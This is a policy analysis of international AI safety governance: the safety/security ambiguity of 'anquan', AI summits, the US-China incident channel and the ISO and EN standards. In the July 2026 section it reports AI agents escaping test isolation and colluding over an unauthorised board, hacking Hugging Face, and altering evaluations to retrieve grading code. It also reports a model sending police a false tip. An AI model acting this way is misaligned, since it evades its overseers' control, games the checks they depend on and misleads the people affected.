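The project also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's recommended some. This was only one question, but it shows how a Chinese assessor could pass Zhipu's and DeepSeek's answers as safe while a European one would probably mark them as faults.

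Sunstein's advice to get more specific backfires for rules on terrorism and social stability. Governments could easily agree that AI shouldn't promote terrorism or destabilise society, but they would disagree about whether a particular post does either. The advice works better for pathogens, because governments that might argue for years about why human life matters could still quickly agree that AI shouldn't provide a recipe for making one.

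ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements will remain over the relationship between the individual, society and the state. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026) proposes a common scale for the values of generative AI but acknowledges that there is no consensus on such standards yet.

Some misleading content is easier to separate from politics. If a model produces a fake tsunami warning, officials in any country can check that no tsunami is coming, and all of them want to prevent a stampede.

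### What *anquan* means in a joint text

Such disagreements are easy to miss in Chinese, where *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, roughly distinguishes safety, which is about a system harming the world around it, from security, which is about threats in the world harming the system. For example, a medical chatbot that recommends a lethal dose has a safety problem, while a thief copying the chatbot's weights is a security problem.

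In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasise national security and crime. The standard Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", so a translation that used it in both names would not show the change.

Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, shows how using one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security can mislead engineers. Suppose a team says its self-driving car has a safeguard for every hazard it has identified. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and changes how the car detects obstacles. If the team calls both kinds of problem *anquan* in its paperwork, reviewers may recheck the list of hazards and never ask for evidence that the car is protected against hackers. Zhao wants technical writers to use a different word, *anbao*, for security, but would keep the names of existing laws.

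Chinese officials use *anquan* even more broadly. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that at a Politburo session in February 2025, Xi Jinping placed AI safety within national security, and AI risks were classed under "public security" alongside disaster prevention. A researcher told China Daily that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 aims to protect national security, social stability and the long-term continuity of humankind. A Western reader might endorse the last of these aims without noticing that "social stability" can mean preventing protests.

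English translations don't solve the problem. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* switches between "safety" and "security" within a few lines. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, EU and Chinese documents, counts *anquan* 196 times in the Chinese texts and translates it simply as "safety".

English speakers don't use "safety" consistently either. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems.

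This ambiguity has led to a dispute over a Chinese industry pledge. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made commitments on AI *anquan*, which the official English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw "a surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers on safeguards. The China Media Project doubts this, because ten of the 17 companies also contributed to China's content standard, which puts political security first. Neither argument is conclusive, because a company can help write censorship rules and still worry about catastrophic risks, and its signature on a pledge doesn't show what its testers look for.

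The same thing could happen to a treaty on "AI safety" with an equally authentic Chinese text. China could report the removal of political posts as compliance, and strictly speaking that would be true. Negotiators can reduce this risk by naming the outcome they want to prevent, such as "help with making a biological weapon", which is much harder to misread in either language. They could also state that the treaty doesn't cover political expression, though China might refuse to sign that.

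### Objections

Some critics argue that safety is inseparable from values, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. Yang says in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* that culture and politics shape the definitions of "safety" and "risk". Zhao explains that an international guide for standards writers defines safety as freedom from *intolerable* risk. Even this engineering definition supports the critics, because no instrument measures what people will tolerate.

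Suppose two governments agree that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and would also speed up vaccine research. One might block the model and the other allow it, even though both fear an epidemic. So the objection is right about borderline cases. It is much weaker for a model that could help almost any amateur make a working pathogen, because that risk would exceed every government's tolerance. Governments can use the same test and agree on a rule for the worst results, while each sets its own limits for less dangerous ones.

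Others worry that a narrow safety agenda will displace people's rights. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that big companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, noted that Kamala Harris had centered policy on "safe AI" even in a speech about harms to individuals and communities.

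Later replies mostly try to bring the two sides together. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting that Lazar co-organised between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds significant overlap in the outcomes the two groups want. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad conception of safety that includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and judges all efforts to prevent harm on their merits.

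That may be good advice for a university or a company, but it would make a treaty harder to agree on, because the more harms negotiators call "safety", the more of their disputes about values they bring into the negotiations. A better reply for governments is that a narrow treaty doesn't require narrow domestic law.

Displacement could still happen through budgets. If a government has 50 AI testers and assigns all of them to biological weapons, nobody is left to check hiring software. Separate funding would help with that, but careful treaty language wouldn't.

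Agreements can also fail when officials try to apply them. Stix and Maas warn that a sloppy agreement may settle on something like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" instead of a certification scheme with named tests. They call this the worst of both worlds, because people stop discussing their differences and still get no usable policy. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* offers "People-Centered and AI for Good" as the basis for global consensus. Hardly anyone would oppose that, but it wouldn't help an official decide what to do about the protest posts.

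The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong made a deeper version of this objection in 2009, arguing that norms with different justifications in different cultures risk becoming too "thin" to mean anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is stronger when several philosophies support it, and point to human rights. This reply is only partly convincing for governments, because if one loses its own reason for supporting a norm, the others' reasons won't necessarily keep it committed. A norm on pathogens looks fairly safe because each government has several strong reasons of its own to support it.

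Stix and Maas add that people who agree without discussing their reasons won't know which cases their agreement covers. For example, two governments might both ban AI systems from helping with work on dangerous viruses, then discover that one of them wants an exception for military research into defences. Governments can limit such surprises by working through difficult examples before they sign.

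### A criterion for separating safety from values

The two cases suggest a practical test for whether a safety matter can be separated from values. Officials from each government would separately review the same evidence of what a model does. The matter is separable if they would all call the behavior dangerous, and would still do so if the user and the target swapped countries.

| What the model does | Same verdict from the same evidence? | Same verdict if the countries swap? |
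|---|---|---|
| Gives working instructions for a contagious pathogen | Yes | Yes |
| Copies itself out of a laboratory and resists shutdown | Yes, if its developer didn't authorise this | Yes |
| Breaks into a foreign power grid | Yes | Not always, because governments value their own hackers |
| Writes posts urging people to protest | No | No, because many governments would tolerate such posts aimed at a rival |
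| Ranks women lower for jobs | Not reliably, because the rules on discrimination differ | Probably |

A "yes" in both columns means that governments can agree on the danger even if their values differ. They would still have to choose how much risk to accept.

When a broad issue fails the test, a narrower part of it may still pass. Governments are unlikely to agree that all AI hacking is dangerous, because some want to use it, but none wants a criminal gang to shut down its hospitals. A rule against giving anonymous users working attacks on hospital systems would therefore be easier to separate from values than a rule on cyberattacks in general.

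## What have governments agreed about AI safety so far?

Governments have agreed on a list of severe dangers from AI and on some broad principles. The EU, the United States and China all signed the 2023 declaration that names the dangers. No international agreement in force requires developers to test models for those dangers or to report accidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to alert each other to AI incidents, but neither has said what counts as an incident.

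### The AI summits

#### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration. The signatories included the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, AI making disinformation worse, and humans failing to control the models.

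Disinformation is an awkward item on this list because Chinese and American officials would often disagree about which posts qualify. But all the signatories agreed to a text that mentions biological risks and loss of control, which is enough for the lowest level of convergence, a shared list of dangers.

The signatories of the first global text on AI safety promised to identify the risks they shared and to build their own policies for dealing with them. They accepted that these policies might differ with each country's circumstances and laws, so they already assumed that countries could share safety concerns while keeping different rules.

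Governments also supported a scientific survey, which became the International AI Safety Report. A smaller group that didn't include China agreed that governments should help test models before release.

#### Seoul, May 2024

Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration in Seoul that named safety, innovation and inclusivity as goals. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more detailed statement. Chinese officials attended but didn't sign it.

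The ministers described two abilities that could make a model a severe risk. One was meaningfully helping terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was escaping human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. This is still the most specific description of unacceptable AI that a large group of governments has signed.

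That description doesn't set a threshold, though, because "meaningfully helping" could mean saving an expert a week or turning an amateur into a competent virologist. The ministers planned to develop proposals for thresholds before the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement contained none.

#### Promises from companies

Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Each company promised to:

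- assess the severe risks of its frontier models
- set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't do so
- publish its plan before the Paris summit

The promise to stop is stronger than anything in the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, neither of which specifies in advance which results rule out a release. But each company sets its own threshold and can change it later, and nobody can fine it for breaking the commitments.

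Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety plan in 2025. The EU, California and New York included part of the idea of such plans in their rules on safety frameworks. These rules were probably easier to pass because many of the companies affected had already promised to write them.

The 17 Chinese companies that signed the industry pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024 promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems, and research the risks of frontier AI. The pledge overlaps a lot with what companies promised in Seoul, but it doesn't commit them to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to stop if they cross them.

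#### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and moved the focus away from safety. Around 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, as did the EU. The statement dealt mainly with jobs, energy use and access to AI, and had little on severe harm.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain was partly complaining that the text was too weak on security, so its refusal, at least, should not be read as a rejection of safety norms.

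#### New Delhi, February 2026

The declaration from India's AI Impact Summit attracted the most signatures. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the EU. They called for secure and trustworthy AI and welcomed a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary shared collection of tools and benchmarks. Most of the declaration was about spreading the benefits of AI.

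The Trump administration could sign this declaration and still oppose international regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the same summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

### The G7 and the UN in the summer of 2026

The firmest AI commitments that G7 leaders made at their meeting in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June were about children. The leaders invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch. They also discussed sharing information about AI incidents, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

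The G7 leaders called for age-appropriate chatbots and coordinated action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also wanted advanced economies to move from separate national rules towards a harmonised and interoperable framework. The G7 made more progress on how chatbots treat children than on catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if safety norms were converging while ethics rules stayed national. The leaders' texts didn't mention the G7's reporting framework for AI developers, which had been updated in May.

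Three weeks later the UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international meeting on AI to bring together all 193 UN members. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, so around 30 members seem to have missed it. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers.

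Before the meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack computers, data and trained people) first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a serious obstacle to a global safety agreement, because a government with no large data centre may reasonably care more about getting one than about the risks from a frontier model in California.

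"Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the dialogue's four themes, but the dialogue ended with a summary by the two co-chairs rather than a text that governments signed. The topics that recur in CADE's account are inequality between countries, human rights, children and cooperation. The US government sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

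A second session will take place in New York in May 2027. The UN General Assembly hasn't yet authorised any sessions after that.

### What the two scientific reports establish

The UN dialogue also received a preliminary report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

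The panel's report and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* name many of the same dangers:

| Subject | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Help with biological and chemical weapons | Biosecurity risks |
| Cyberattacks | A form of malicious use | A harm that is already happening |
| Deepfakes | Fraud, blackmail and sexual images | Harassment |
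| Control | Loss of control, as a kind of malfunction | AI agents improving faster than reliable ways to control them |
| Effects on users | Weaker human autonomy, including through reliance on AI | Weaker autonomy, and links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health harm |
| Jobs | Disruption of the labour market | Disruption of the labour market |
| Inequality between countries | Not one of its main risks | A central concern |

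The UN panel covers more topics, including human rights, culture and the environment. It found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The panel argues that other countries need the ability to shape AI as well as access to it.

Both groups of scientists also found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a model. This finding may be more useful to negotiators than the list of dangers because it explains why governments struggle to agree on thresholds, which are hard to set for risks that nobody measures reliably.

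The UN panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. By November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If a panel reports only once a year, its findings will often be out of date by the time diplomats discuss them.

The two reports aren't fully independent confirmation of each other, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Neither shows how likely each danger is.

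#### Why the UN panel made no recommendations

Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its role of supplying evidence. This seems sensible, since if the panel had recommended licences for frontier models, the US government would have had an easy reason to dismiss its findings on biosecurity. The International AI Safety Report doesn't recommend policies either.

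Because the panel doesn't suggest what governments should do, a government can praise the science and do nothing. This is awkward because the panel itself warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel plans a shorter paper on how well different governance instruments work, which may bring it closer to giving advice.

### The United States and China

#### Geneva and Lima, 2024

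American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two governments' accounts:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" |
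| Main complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI industry |
| Who led the delegation | The National Security Council and the State Department | The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| View of global governance | Building a "global consensus", without endorsing a central role for the UN | A central role for the UN |

The Chinese government sent diplomats who handle relations with America, supported by technical agencies. Geopolitechs takes this as a sign that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialised discussion of AI risks.

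In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, it was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed this. The principle is clear and addresses an outcome both countries fear, but the leaders didn't say how much control is enough. An officer who has 30 seconds to approve a strike that an AI system recommends is technically in control. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to confirm that a human has even that much control.

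After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in more safety talks and concentrated on chip exports. But after he visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to put them up "when we are competing with each other". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was keener and talked about a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

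#### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

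OpenAI called this a "warning shot". Five of its agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one July case, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police marked the tip as spam and complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

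These incidents are good evidence that loss of control belongs on a list of shared dangers, since the agents got past their restrictions without anyone telling them to. It's less clear that the incidents led to the September agreement. The United States and China had already agreed in May to talk, and neither government mentions the break-ins in its account of the agreement.

#### The September agreement

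Zhang (2026) notes in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and an incident channel.

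The Chinese and American governments published separate accounts. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes its passage on AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI as item seven.

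| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Announced | Not mentioned |

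The two texts match on everything important, but their disagreement about names could matter. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Most researchers use the term for AI that is far more capable than humans. An official who used the researchers' definition could argue that no "SI incident" has ever happened, because no such system exists yet.

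The governments also disagree about what the dialogue might lead to. Washington sees the talks as a substitute for global rules, while Beijing wants both. Kratsios said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was ready to keep talking to the United States and wanted the UN at the centre of global AI governance (Xinhua, 2026, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*).

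The two militaries also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability last. This is plausible if the meetings take place, because officials who talk every few months can keep talking when their presidents fall out.

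#### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be a step towards shared tests, though it is much easier than running the same procedure.

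Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour. In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". At the wider leaders' meeting that day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

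The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, which isn't in the Chinese account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but then that it shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions".

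Those are very different promises. If an armed drone picked out and destroyed a single truck without asking anyone, it would break a rule about any military decision, but probably not a rule about major operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's claim but too general to confirm it.

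It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange happened as a separate meeting. The Korea Times took the White House's wording to mean the Shenzhen summit itself. Neither Xiong nor AsiaOne reports a session of the dialogue or the opening of the incident channel. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

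#### What is still undefined

An incident channel is for emergencies such as AI agents escaping from a test at a Chinese company and breaking into American hospitals. If the Chinese government learned about the escape first, it could use the channel to warn the Americans, who could easily mistake the accident for an attack by the Chinese state.

Officials in Beijing would first have to decide whether the escape was serious enough to report. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the governments haven't made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. Before the summit, the Americans proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan. An incident affecting forty hospitals would presumably qualify, but one affecting a single hospital might not, nor might an escape that the company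 stopped in time. The break-in at Hugging Face would also be a difficult case, since an American company's agents attacked another American company.

They would also need to know whom to call. Neither government has named the office that will run its end of the channel or said whether staff will be available on nights and weekends. Bessent's Treasury negotiated the channel for the United States, although the National Security Council and the State Department led the talks in 2024. A finance ministry may not have staff who can tell a runaway AI agent from an ordinary computer virus.

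Then there is the question of what happens after the call. Berkowitz points out that the kinds of notification each side would give are also unclear. Nor have the governments publicly settled whether:

- there is a deadline for the first alert
- the alert has to identify the company and the model
- the other side has to reply, or help to stop the agents
- the information stays confidential
- a government can use an admission as grounds for sanctions

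The last of these could determine whether anyone uses the channel. If China admitted that one of its companies had lost control of a model, the United States might respond by tightening limits on chips. Without protection against that, a government has a strong reason to keep quiet and hope that nobody traces the attack.

A government can also share only what it knows. The US executive order of June 2026 doesn't require companies to report incidents, and California's law gives them up to 15 days to report them unless lives are in imminent danger. The US government could therefore learn about an American company's accident after the Chinese government had noticed the damage.

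Even a vague channel is better than none, because officials who have each other's phone numbers could work out the details during an emergency. But as long as neither side has a duty to call, a government that stays silent doesn't break the agreement.

### Where each agreement falls on the five levels

None of these agreements goes beyond shared principles. The one clear shared requirement, to have written safety frameworks, came from similar rules in the EU and American states rather than from a treaty.

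The summit texts also became vaguer as the number of signatories grew. The most specific text, from Seoul, had 28 signatories, not including China, while New Delhi's had about three times as many and barely mentioned severe harm. But a small group doesn't guarantee precision. Only two governments had to agree on the incident channel, and they still didn't define an incident.

| Agreement | Which of the EU, US and China joined | Highest level reached | Why it goes no higher |
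|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | All three | Shared list of dangers, with some general principles | Each country chooses its own policies |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | EU and US | Shared principles, with the most specific list of dangers | The planned thresholds never appeared |
| Company commitments, 2024 | None, as companies made them | None between governments | Voluntary, and each company sets its own limits |
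| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | US and China | Shared principle | No definition of human control and no way to check it |
| Paris statement, 2025 | EU and China | Shared principles, mostly outside safety | The US refused to sign, and the text had little on severe harm |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | All three | Shared principles | Voluntary, and mostly about the benefits of AI |
| G7 at Évian, 2026 | EU and US | Shared principles on protecting children | Leaders discussed incident sharing without setting duties |
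| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | All three took part | None | The co-chairs wrote a summary, and governments signed nothing |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | Shared principle that governments should warn each other | No threshold and no duty to send an alert |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | US and China, according to Bessent | Shared principle, if his account is right | No published text, and the Chinese account doesn't mention it |

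## How do standards, mapping documents and common reports connect different rules?

Standards, mapping documents and common reports let a developer reuse some of its safety work in several countries. A company can record once who is responsible for a model's risks, how it tested the model and what it found, then draw on those records for officials in Brussels, California and Beijing. It still has to meet each government's own limits, and its work on European fundamental rights won't help much with Chinese content rules. A European standard with legal force would be the strongest of these links, but none exists yet for frontier models.

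Faveri and colleagues point to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. They note that companies don't know which ones to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. ISO published it in December 2023 with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. As ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) sets out, it applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so OpenAI and a bank with a chatbot could both apply for a certificate. The company:

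1. chooses which of its products or services to include
2. gives particular people responsibility for them
3. assesses the risks and the effects on people outside the company, and decides what to do about them
4. keeps records, monitors the results and audits itself
5. hires an outside firm to check all of this

Private certification firms, not ISO, inspect organizations against ISO's standards, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies have approved BSI, a British certifier, so an American customer can rely on its audits without knowing anything about the firm.

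The think tank CEPA calls the standard AI's first global trust mark and reports that Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, all hold certificates. But a certificate may cover only part of a company. The one AWS announced in November 2024 covered four named services and offered no assurance about the others.

An obvious objection is that these certificates assess management and provide little evidence about whether a model is safe. CEPA accepts this, noting that a certificate can't guarantee that nobody will misuse Claude. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that the problem is worse for AI than for ordinary computer security, because an auditor can check how a company controls its passwords, but a model may respond differently to a prompt that nobody tried before certification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured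 Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that when a company builds on somebody else's model, the supplier can update the model after the audit, without the company's control.

OpenAI and Anthropic both held certificates by August 2026, and agents from both companies had got out of test environments that summer. This doesn't prove the certificates are useless, because the audits may not have covered those experiments and nobody knows how many accidents the companies would have had without their management systems. But a regulator would be foolish to treat a certificate as evidence that a particular model is safe to release. A certificate is more useful after an accident, when investigators want to know who was in charge and where the records are.

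### How a European standard gains legal force

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI, such as hiring software, to have a quality management system, but the Act describes this only in general terms. A harmonised standard supplies the detail. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that officials assume it complies with the law unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission describes the steps:

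1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard on a particular subject.
2. Their joint AI committee drafts it, with experts from industry, universities and civil society.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against the AI Act.
4. If the text is good enough, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses.

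By late October 2026, the only standard to have completed these steps was EN 18286, which covers quality management for makers of high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC approved it in the summer, and the reference appeared on 14 October, according to the Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything," which seems overstated for a quality management standard.

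The presumption extends only to the requirements that a standard covers. EN 18286 mainly deals with Article 17 of the Act, on quality systems. A maker of hiring software that follows it would still have to show separately that it had managed risks properly and chosen decent training data. Standards on those subjects aren't ready:

| Subject | European standard | Status in autumn 2026 | Presumption under the AI Act? |
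|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management for high-risk AI | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since 14 October | Yes |
| General management of AI | EN ISO/IEC 42001 | Approved in March | No |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft; German public comments closed on 11 November | Not yet |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft; sent out for comment in May | Not yet |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft; sent out for comment in May | Not yet |

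The dates for the drafts come from DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), published by Germany's standards body, and from the catalogue entries for CEN's *prEN 18229-1* and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the joint committee has published 18 standards and has 35 in development, more than the table suggests. One of the published standards sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. Publishing a standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

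The drafters missed the Commission's deadlines of April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the comment round went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the committee would deal with the comments in the next edition. This is faster, but a company could follow a standard with flaws that its drafters already know about.

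Transparency is also a concern, because these committees are private bodies whose documents can change who has to prove what in a dispute. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

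According to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not requested a standard for frontier models by October 2026. Developers have the Code of Practice instead, which gives no presumption of conformity. The EU has therefore built its firmest link for products like hiring software, where governments disagree most about values, and has a voluntary code for biological weapons and loss of control, where they agree more.

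#### Why the EU didn't just use the ISO standard

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without changes, and standards bodies in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, had to adopt it by September 2026. But the Commission says that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality system the AI Act requires, which is why it asked for EN 18286.

The split extends beyond quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that in 2024 Europe's AI standards committee, citing the European context, declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and the IEC.

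ISO management systems and the draft European risk standard differ in whose risks they cover. An ISO management system helps an organisation pursue its own objectives, so a company might list a lawsuit or bad publicity among its risks. The company must also assess effects on individuals and society, but it has a lot of freedom in how it weighs them. The draft European standard covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and DIN states that it isn't for risks to organisations. If biased hiring software saved an employer money and nobody sued, a careless manager could rate the risk as low under the ISO approach, but that rating would be much harder to defend under the European one.

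### Crosswalks

The best-known crosswalks match other frameworks, clause by clause, to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST has published a crosswalk between its framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and Singapore has mapped AI Verify, its government-backed testing framework, to both. AI Verify combines technical tests, such as whether a model treats groups differently, with a checklist on how the company runs its AI.

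The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both address who is responsible for a model's risks. The NIST framework calls for a company to document roles and lines of communication, and ISO/IEC 42001 has a clause on roles, responsibilities and authorities. A crosswalk would put these provisions side by side, and a company that had written a decent organisation chart for one could use it for the other.

The EU's Code of Practice covers the same subject as the ISO clause but requires much more. Developers must allocate four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company that put one manager in charge of everything might satisfy the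 ISO clause, but it would struggle to show the AI Office that someone independent was checking that manager's work.

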